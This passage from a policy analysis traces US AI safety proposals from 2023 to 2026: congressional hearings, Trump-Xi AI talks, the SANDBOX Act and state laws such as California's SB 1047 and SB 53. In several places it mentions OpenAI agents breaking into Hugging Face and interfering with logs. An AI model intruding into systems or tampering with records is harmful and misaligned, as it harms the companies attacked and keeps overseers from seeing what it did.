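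Trump kept this position in 2026. In the week of Xi's visit, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright. But he was willing to deal with China directly. After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) noted that the leaders made no binding commitment and that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

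The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

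Russell had foreseen progress on military uses of AI. In a footnote to his testimony, he pointed out that both countries already opposed letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and he called this "an excellent opportunity" for arms control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly committed to human control over nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more decisions, though "involved" could mean as little as approving what a machine recommends. The agreement would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no military was using them.

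### Whether a shared interest is enough

Russell's case for a global agreement takes only two sentences. With one unstated premise added, it runs as follows:

- Every state wants AI systems to remain safe and under human control.
- No state can secure this alone, because a dangerous system built elsewhere could still reach it.
- States with a common interest have reached agreements before, on the chemicals called CFCs that damage the ozone layer and on nuclear safety.
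- Agreement on AI should therefore be possible.

The Bletchley declaration and Xi's statement support the first premise, at least as a description of what governments say they want. Bengio supplied the second premise when he pointed out that the internet and computer viruses cross national borders. But a shared interest may not lead to an agreement, because a country may want everyone to be careful and still gain by being less careful than its rival.

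A simple model shows when this happens. Two countries each choose whether to race or to hold back. A country that races alone takes an advantage worth g from the other, and if both race, the advantages cancel. Each country that races also adds a probability q of a disaster that would cost both countries L. Whatever its rival does, a country gains by racing if

g > q × L.

Let g be 10 and L be 1,000. If q is 0.5 per cent, racing adds an expected loss of 5, so both countries race. Each then faces a combined risk of about 1 per cent, an expected loss of 10, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. A treaty could help them if each could check on the other. If q is 2 per cent, the expected loss from racing is 20, and each country should hold back even without a treaty. Convincing governments that the risk is high could therefore achieve as much as a treaty, which is a good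 argument for an international scientific report.

CFCs were closer to the second case. American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from cutting them even if it acted alone, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, much like Bengio's commercial barriers. Frontier models have no comparable substitute, and Trump describes being first as the whole prize.

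Nuclear safety is a better precedent for a modest agreement. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The incident channel between the United States and China could grow into something similar for AI. But under the main treaty on nuclear power plant safety, countries review one another's reports and no inspectors enforce the rules, and neither that treaty nor the accident convention made rivals give up an advantage.

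Verification would be harder for AI than for CFCs. When factories in eastern China released a banned CFC after 2012, scientists detected it in air samples from South Korea and Japan. A training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to count chips and check how data centres used them. Even if inspectors accounted for 98 per cent of the advanced chips in a country that had a million, the missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days, at the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100.

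One reply is that a treaty does not have to catch every violation. A country with 20,000 hidden chips would have a fiftieth of the computing power of one that openly used a million, so it would not win a race by cheating. This is reassuring if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, but much less so if any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous, because the country could still train such a model on its hidden chips, and better algorithms would help it do so sooner.

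Rivalry with China is partly a reason for an agreement, because countries that trust each other have less need for inspectors. Sanders's example, the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, supports this, since it eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. But that treaty covered weapons both governments could define and count, and Trump and Xi have not defined superintelligence. American chip policy also makes bargaining harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new restrictions, imposed around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, as a test of the improved relationship.

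Casar and some of his critics disagree about whether an American pause or an international agreement should come first. Roll Call reported that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable if China would use the pause to catch up. But an American negotiator asking China to accept limits would have little to offer if no American law could impose the same limits at home. A law that took effect only when China accepted equivalent rules would address both concerns, though it would leave Americans unprotected until then.

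The sovereignty objection is that foreign officials should not decide what American companies may build. Under Bengio's plan, American regulators would enforce the rules, but the UN agency he proposes would help write them, and an agency like the IAEA would also need to carry out inspections. The United States has accepted inspections of private companies before. In 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into American chemical plants. One of the Senate's 28 conditions forbids sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. A similar condition in an AI treaty could let inspectors test a model on its developer's premises but forbid them to take a copy of the weights.

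## The turn towards innovation in 2025 and how far it held

The American government's retreat from international AI safety work in 2025 was part of a wider change in policy. There is strong evidence that the White House and the Republicans who now ran Congress shifted their priorities towards faster AI development. But Congress had not enacted any of the main proposals from the scientists' 2023 safety testimony before 2025, so it had little to abandon, and senators introduced a major safety bill before the end of the year.

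### What ended and what replaced it

Congress's unfinished AI bills expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, before the new president took office. Among them was S. 5616, Romney's bill for a review of models before release, which was 15 days old. At a hearing four months later, Maria Cantwell complained that seven AI bills approved by the Senate Commerce Committee had stalled in the last weeks of the session. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), she blamed Ted Cruz, who she thought had not been ready to negotiate.

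She did not mention in her complaint that Democrats controlled the Senate's schedule until the day the bills expired. The bills she named dealt with technical standards, scholarships and small businesses, and would not have required anyone to get a licence. Their failure shows that even mild AI bills were hard to pass before the change of government.

The White House changed direction much more clearly. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, which ended developers' duty to report large training runs. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave officials 180 days to write a plan and imposed no new duties on developers.

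In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. However, CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025, almost two years after Russell and Bengio testified. It lists more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centres and power, and American leadership abroad. Under the plan, agencies were to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems. It included some of the testing and research that the scientists wanted, but none of the compulsory rules.

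### Two hearings compared

Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025 and called a hearing on AI for 8 May. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the hearing's purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. The table compares this hearing with the one where Russell and Bengio testified.

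| | 25 July 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation |
| Held by | A Judiciary subcommittee | The full Commerce Committee |
| Chair | Blumenthal, a Democrat | Cruz, a Republican |
| Witnesses | Two professors and a chief executive | Four company executives |
| Senators present | 5 | 22 |
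| Length | Just over two hours | Just over three hours |

The executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

When Hawley asked at the 2023 hearing what Congress should do immediately, the witnesses talked about a new agency, recalls, safety research and testing. At the 2025 hearing, Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked what the witnesses needed from government to win the AI race, "in five words or less". Smith asked for more electricians and broader AI education. Su wanted policies to help companies run faster, Intrator wanted large projects to be easier to build, and Altman asked for help with the supply chain and for "sensible policy".

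Cruz compared AI with the early internet, which he said had flourished in America under a "light touch" while European rules drove investment away. He described Biden's order as an attempt to copy Europe. He also worried about technical standards, because he thought the word "standards" was often code for regulation. But when Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the government's standards institute needed to set AI standards, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman thought such standards could be helpful but were not necessary.

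The comparison exaggerates the change in one respect, because the two committees have different jobs. The Commerce Committee oversees whole industries and often hears from executives, while Blumenthal's subcommittee had set out to write rules. Following people who took part in both periods is a better test. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, had cosponsored S. 5616 less than five months before the May hearing. There he asked about data privacy, government spending on cybersecurity, and AI for places with slow internet connections, but he did not ask the heads of two leading AI companies about the review that the bill would have imposed on them.

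The Democrats did not defend licensing either. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said he didn't think anyone, "even on this side of the dais", was proposing European-style approval before release. No one on his committee proposed it that day, and his remark is some of the best evidence that licensing had lost support in both parties.

### Altman's reversal

In May 2023, Altman had proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes those words alongside Altman's later position. In his written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman called regulations that encourage safety essential. He also told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

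Two years later Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." The other three witnesses broadly agreed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that Altman was speaking in the same building with a different party in power.

Cruz's question invited that answer and misdescribed European law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit risks, but it does not require them to get government approval before release. Altman had still reversed his position, because in 2023 he had recommended requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval.

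Altman still wanted some rules. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, and he supported a single federal framework with a light touch. He also valued tests by outside experts. He said he had changed his position because the more he learned about how the world works, the more he feared that regulation could go too far. A delayed approval would also have cost OpenAI far more than in 2023. Altman told the committee that more than 500 million people now used ChatGPT every week.

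Smith also changed his position. He had supported licences for advanced models in September 2023, but in May 2025 he warned that "preapproval requirements" would slow innovation. Near the end of the same hearing, he said it would help the industry if the federal government led on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He may have wanted something like the government's existing voluntary tests, since a review need not include the power to refuse approval.

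Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders. The senators' attitude had also changed. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025), Goldman described them as largely friendly and deferential to Altman.

### The SANDBOX Act

At the May hearing Cruz promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", an arrangement that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. He introduced it as the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. The bill would let a company that wanted to develop or use AI ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation that stood in its way. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the regulation would normally have 90 days to respond. A waiver would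 last two years, and renewals could extend it to a total of ten.

Cruz's bill is close to the reverse of a licensing system, because an existing rule would stop applying to a company once an official approved its application. Both systems require an application that sets out the risks, so the paperwork might be similar. But a licence applicant could not proceed if an official did nothing, whereas under Cruz's bill the White House office could treat an agency's silence as a lack of objection.

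The bill would have had little direct effect on the dangers that Russell and Bengio described. Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier models, so there were none to waive. Companies using AI in regulated industries, such as makers of software that reads medical scans, had the most to gain. Cruz had also said in May that his bill would prevent excessive state regulation, but the version he introduced dealt only with federal rules.

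### Concern about safety in 2025

Members of Congress kept working on AI safety during 2025, though mostly outside the Commerce Committee's main hearing. A week after that hearing, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect AI company employees who report security dangers. Schatz and Hawley were among its cosponsors.

In June, at a hearing of the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of an advanced AI system. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. His position is close to Russell's rule that the developer must prove safety. The hearing was about competition with China, so wanting to win the race did not stop members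 from worrying about losing control of AI.

The May hearing dealt with safety more than its title suggests, though mostly in written questions that senators sent afterwards. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked Altman whether the law should ban AI with a superhuman ability to persuade people. Such a ban would have been a red line of the kind Russell proposed. Altman wrote that OpenAI's systems had robust safeguards and that the goal was "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but did not say whether he favoured a ban. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still kept the safety promises it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Altman said it remained committed to them.

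Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, their bill for compulsory government tests, on 29 September 2025, less than three weeks after Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. The two bills show that Republicans were divided. Cruz chaired the committee that received both, which gave his approach a large practical advantage.

### The professors who testified

University professors continued to testify in 2025, but usually on other subjects. In April Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, spoke to a House Science subcommittee about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had surprised American developers. She recommended open research and stronger data protection. In July Hawley held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books to train their models. Professors Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, Edward Lee of Santa Clara University and Bhamati Viswanathan of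 New England Law in Boston testified and disagreed over whether copyright law allows this. In September the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, of the University of North Carolina and the American Psychological Association, asked for protections for children and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed psychologists.

Paul Ohm, the only professor at the September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents, proposed strict liability for serious harm. He also said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might cover some incidents, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" without a new statute, as Liu reported. Neither Russell nor Bengio testified at any of these hearings.

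Scientists with similar concerns also reached senators through a private briefing, which Bernie Sanders arranged for members of both parties on 16 September 2026. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for an "FDA for AI" after the briefing (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Russell and Marcus had both used drug approval as their model in 2023.

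A private briefing may persuade a senator who would not want to show doubt in public, but it leaves no official record, and nobody with an opposing view has to be invited. The public cannot check what the scientists claimed or compare it with a later bill.

### The proposals return with other speakers

By September 2026, others had taken up much of what the professors asked for in 2023. The table shows similarities but doesn't prove that one person influenced another.

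| Proposal | Who made it in 2023 | Who made a similar one in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Russell, Marcus, Altman | Tegmark; Sanders and Casar in their bill to ban superintelligence |
| A Cabinet-level agency | Marcus | Sanders and Casar |
| A working off switch | Russell | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Limits on the use of computing power | Bengio | Daniel Kokotajlo |
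| Independent checks on developers | Bengio, Altman | Marius Hobbhahn; Obernolte and Trahan in the FRONTIER Act |

Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI's development at OpenAI, estimated in his opening remarks on 30 September that there was a 50 per cent chance companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested cutting the share to, for example, 10 per cent, and using the rest for safety research and customers. Unlike a compute threshold, the proposal would limit what a company does with its chips, whatever the size of any one training run. To enforce it, officials would have to distinguish research from other uses, and a company could easily relabel its research.

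By 2026, current and former company employees had an advantage over professors. In 2023 Russell and Bengio were mostly warning about what future systems might do, and their scientific reputations made the warnings credible. After AI agents had broken into real companies, senators wanted to know what had happened inside OpenAI, and a university scientist would usually know even less about that than METR, the evaluation group that examined the Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo complained that METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could study only one of several incidents.

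Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that former AI researchers, including Jacob Coxon, also took the warnings to the New York City Council, where they testified on 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

### September 2026

The political mood changed quickly in early September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called their companies' products a threat to human existence. According to Solender, several new bipartisan efforts followed within a week. In their letter asking for a vote on S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate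 the industry and others to help it grow.

On 24 September two Democrats, Schatz and Chris Coons of Delaware, and two Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, proposed a transparency bill. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban on superintelligence the day before. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that their bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp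 up* (2026).

Cruz's change of position is the most striking. In May 2025 he had led four executives in condemning prior approval. Sixteen months later he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. He had not become a general supporter of regulation, since he stopped Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board the same month. But the leading advocate of light regulation was now willing to discuss a power to block models, so the consensus of 2025 had broken down.

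Republican leaders still opposed legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for six weeks without acting. The next day President Trump wrote that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a hoax. He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In 2025 the president and the leading companies had both opposed strict rules, but now he was arguing against some of those companies as well as safety campaigners.

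Other members of the administration took the risks more seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early October that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks, and that the United States would propose an incident warning system to China. He also said that alarm without solutions was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The administration preferred voluntary promises from companies and talks with China, neither of which needed a vote in Congress.

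### The election and the plans for January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. A subpoena would be harder for Altman to refuse than Hawley's invitation, which he declined in September.

Democrats have not agreed on how to use their majority. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails. One senator wanted a select committee, a temporary body for a particular subject. In September, Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan one for the House. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) recommends a single committee drawn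 from both chambers. The think tank argues that the danger from automated AI research is great and urgent enough to need decisive action.

AI bills currently go to at least half a dozen committees, so a select committee could reduce delay and let members build expertise. But many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations. The House climate committee of 2019 to 2022, for example, published a plan of more than 500 pages but had no power to send bills to the floor. Congress already received 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024 from a House task force led by Lieu and Obernolte. Another committee would add something new only if the chambers let it approve legislation, which would require the chairs of existing committees to give up some control.

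Existing committees could also spend much of their time on other matters. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) collected members' investigation plans in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The plans covered data centres, surveillance, chips, and ties between the White House and technology companies, as well as AI policy. In late November Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats had chosen as the next Speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Such inquiries concern alleged business misconduct and abuse of power rather than model safety, though they might uncover useful evidence about AI.

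The outgoing House majority kept its emphasis on the benefits of AI. On 1 December a House subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is improving American lives, under the heading "Innovation at Work" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). After January Democrats will choose the titles of House hearings and most of the witnesses. To pass a law, they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough support to override his veto. In his September post, Trump promised that AI would not be stopped during his term.

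### Why priorities changed

Party control explains the hearings of 2025 better than anything else. The majority chooses a committee's subjects and most of its witnesses, and Cruz credited the election for the new approach. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he was glad that voters had chosen Trump and a Republican Congress, which he believed were focused on "beating China". But party control does not explain why safety proposals were already getting weaker. In 2024, while Democrats still controlled the Senate and Biden was president, Romney's group replaced its proposed licence with a review that presumed approval.

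Rivalry with China gave supporters of faster development their most effective argument. Both parties had worried about China for years, but DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the American lead look small. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said at the May hearing that it was only about six months. If she was right, a year-long licensing process could have erased the lead, while a quick test or a duty to report accidents would have reduced it much less. Smith also argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and wrote in his statement that other countries would use American AI only if they trusted it. On that view, credible safety standards could help the United States compete.

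Industry lobbying supported the change. On the day of the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) endorsed Cruz's rejection of "heavy-handed regulation". That August, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that opposed candidates who favoured strict AI rules, with more than $100 million. But lobbying is a poor explanation for why licensing in particular failed. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences in 2023, and Congress still did not pass them. The companies' later opposition mainly meant that supporters of licensing could no longer argue that even they wanted to be regulated.

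The weaknesses of the proposals probably mattered more than politicians admitted in 2025. Licensing requires a safety test, and no accepted test existed. Most of the ideas that gained support from both parties in 2026 can work without one. The main exception is the power to block a release. Even without agreement on how safe a model must be, officials can require a company to disclose its safety practices, report an intrusion, install an off switch or pay for damage.

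## Safety proposals in the state legislatures

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the safety of frontier models. The laws make developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. None requires a licence, an off switch or the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Members of Congress have since copied much of what the states require into federal bills, and they disagree about whether a federal law should replace the state ones.

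### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, released an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023, the same month as Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an early version of the bill. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would first have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities. It would have had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude them, it would have needed safeguards, including an off switch, before training began. This came close to Russell's rule that the developer must prove safety, although no official would have had to agree with the developer's answer.

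By June legislators had dropped the certificate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a version limited to models that also cost more than $100 million in computing power. Their developers would have had to:

- be able to shut down the training run, the model and any modified versions they controlled
- write a safety protocol and name the tests that would give reasonable assurance of safety
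- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- from 2028, obtain a certificate from an auditor accredited by the state

Under the bill, a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an academic, would have overseen a new state office. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut that customer off. This requirement resembles Bengio's proposal to monitor the owners of machines as well as developers. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

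The bill's shutdown clause is the part closest to Russell's testimony. He wanted a mechanism that would stop a system and all its copies, while the bill covered only copies under the developer's control. The Assembly committee reassured open-source programmers that models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

Amendments in August weakened the bill again, requiring developers to take only "reasonable care". thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the state could fine a careless developer only if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise the attorney general could only ask a court for an order. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* kept the shutdown duty, annual audits and the board, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The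 Senate had approved the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### Professors on both sides

Russell and Bengio campaigned together for SB 1047. In August 2024 they, Hinton and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, told the governor and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They argued that it was moderate, noting that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

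A year earlier, Russell and Bengio had asked the United States Senate for licences, one of their main proposals. In the letter, they defended SB 1047 partly on the ground that it did not require them. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since they called the bill a "first step". They also returned to Russell's comparison with food safety rules, complaining that dangerous AI systems face fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

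The four professors said they would have preferred federal rules but turned to a state because they considered Congress gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, which made it harder for agencies to act without new legislation.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led the academic opposition. As Fortune (2024) reported, Li wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller developers. Because the threshold was $100 million, few small developers would have trained a covered model themselves. But many build on large models that other companies publish, and those companies might have stopped publishing them if they were responsible for what others did with the weights.

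The Assembly committee's figures support this worry. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had retrained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the original threshold. Yet OpenAI has said that its models begin to behave differently after extra training on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 units of text. A leaked estimate put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion units, 65 million times as much. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety while strangers retrained it up to the 3 × 10^25 limit.

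California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also opposed the bill, KQED reported. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats warned that it would push developers towards closed models. They also cited expert testimony from an October 2023 congressional hearing that, in their view, "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions.

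In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He convened a group of experts to recommend such rules. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

### What three states enacted

The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow it. The state Senate had already approved the bill by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

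SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own published promises. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks from retaliation.

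The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in its newsletter *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown duty, audits, board and ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and it reduced CalCompute to a consortium that would plan a computing cluster. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations.

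Another weakness became clear in 2026. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and accounts of the break-in mentioned no injuries. Because the agents had interfered with logs, OpenAI might still have had to report the event under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

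New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with support from Bengio and Hinton. Much like SB 1047, that version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law follows SB 53 instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

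New York added to California's model by shortening the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requiring large developers to keep a current record of their ownership on file with the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois adopted both changes in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. New York and Illinois can each fine a repeat offender up to $3 million. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, so one state has now enacted the mandatory independent audits that Bengio requested in 2023. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 315 does not license the auditors. Virginia's legislators considered licensing auditors in 2026 but ordered a study instead.

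| Proposal | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | None | None | None, but large developers file ownership details | None, but large developers file ownership details |
| Red line | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None after amendment | None |
| Recall or shutdown | Shutdown capability before training | None | None | None |
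| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Public computing | CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | None | None |

### What a state cannot supply

The Constitution forbids states from making treaties and gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so California could not join Bengio's international agreement or decide which countries may buy AI chips. It could refuse to buy AI products from companies that break its rules, but that would put little pressure on a foreign government.

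States face practical limits as well as legal ones, including money. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) estimates that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million. The National Science Foundation's budget that year was more than 3,000 times as large. States also lack the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons, which testers need to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one.

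A state can regulate companies based elsewhere. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, and Bengio and colleagues argued that no large company would leave the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one large state's rule about training can change the model people use nationwide.

### Did the proposals migrate?

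For Russell and Bengio, at least, these laws were the 2023 proposals moved from Washington to the states after Congress failed to act. Both professors gave congressional gridlock as a reason for supporting SB 1047. Senator Wiener's office publicised Bengio's support and an article he published in *Fortune* on the day of the Assembly vote.

Wiener published his outline while Blumenthal and Hawley still hoped to pass a law by the end of 2023, so he did not wait for Congress to fail. The outside groups that sponsored SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center had organised the May 2023 statement on extinction that Russell, Bengio and Amodei signed. This shared background could explain why the bill and the Senate witnesses had similar ideas, even if the bill borrowed nothing from the testimony.

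The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis identifies Russell as a signatory of a March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and Bengio as a signatory of the extinction statement. It also quotes an article Russell co-wrote on how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had revised its definition of AI. The committee drew on the revised definition and others to draft its own, and very similar wording is now in SB 53. There is therefore a documented route from Russell's work to a state statute, but for the definition of AI rather than any of his safety proposals.

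The numbers in SB 1047 came from President Biden's 2023 order, not from the hearings. According to the same analysis, the bill used the order's 10^26 threshold. Its definition of a large computing cluster, 10^20 operations per second, also matches the order.

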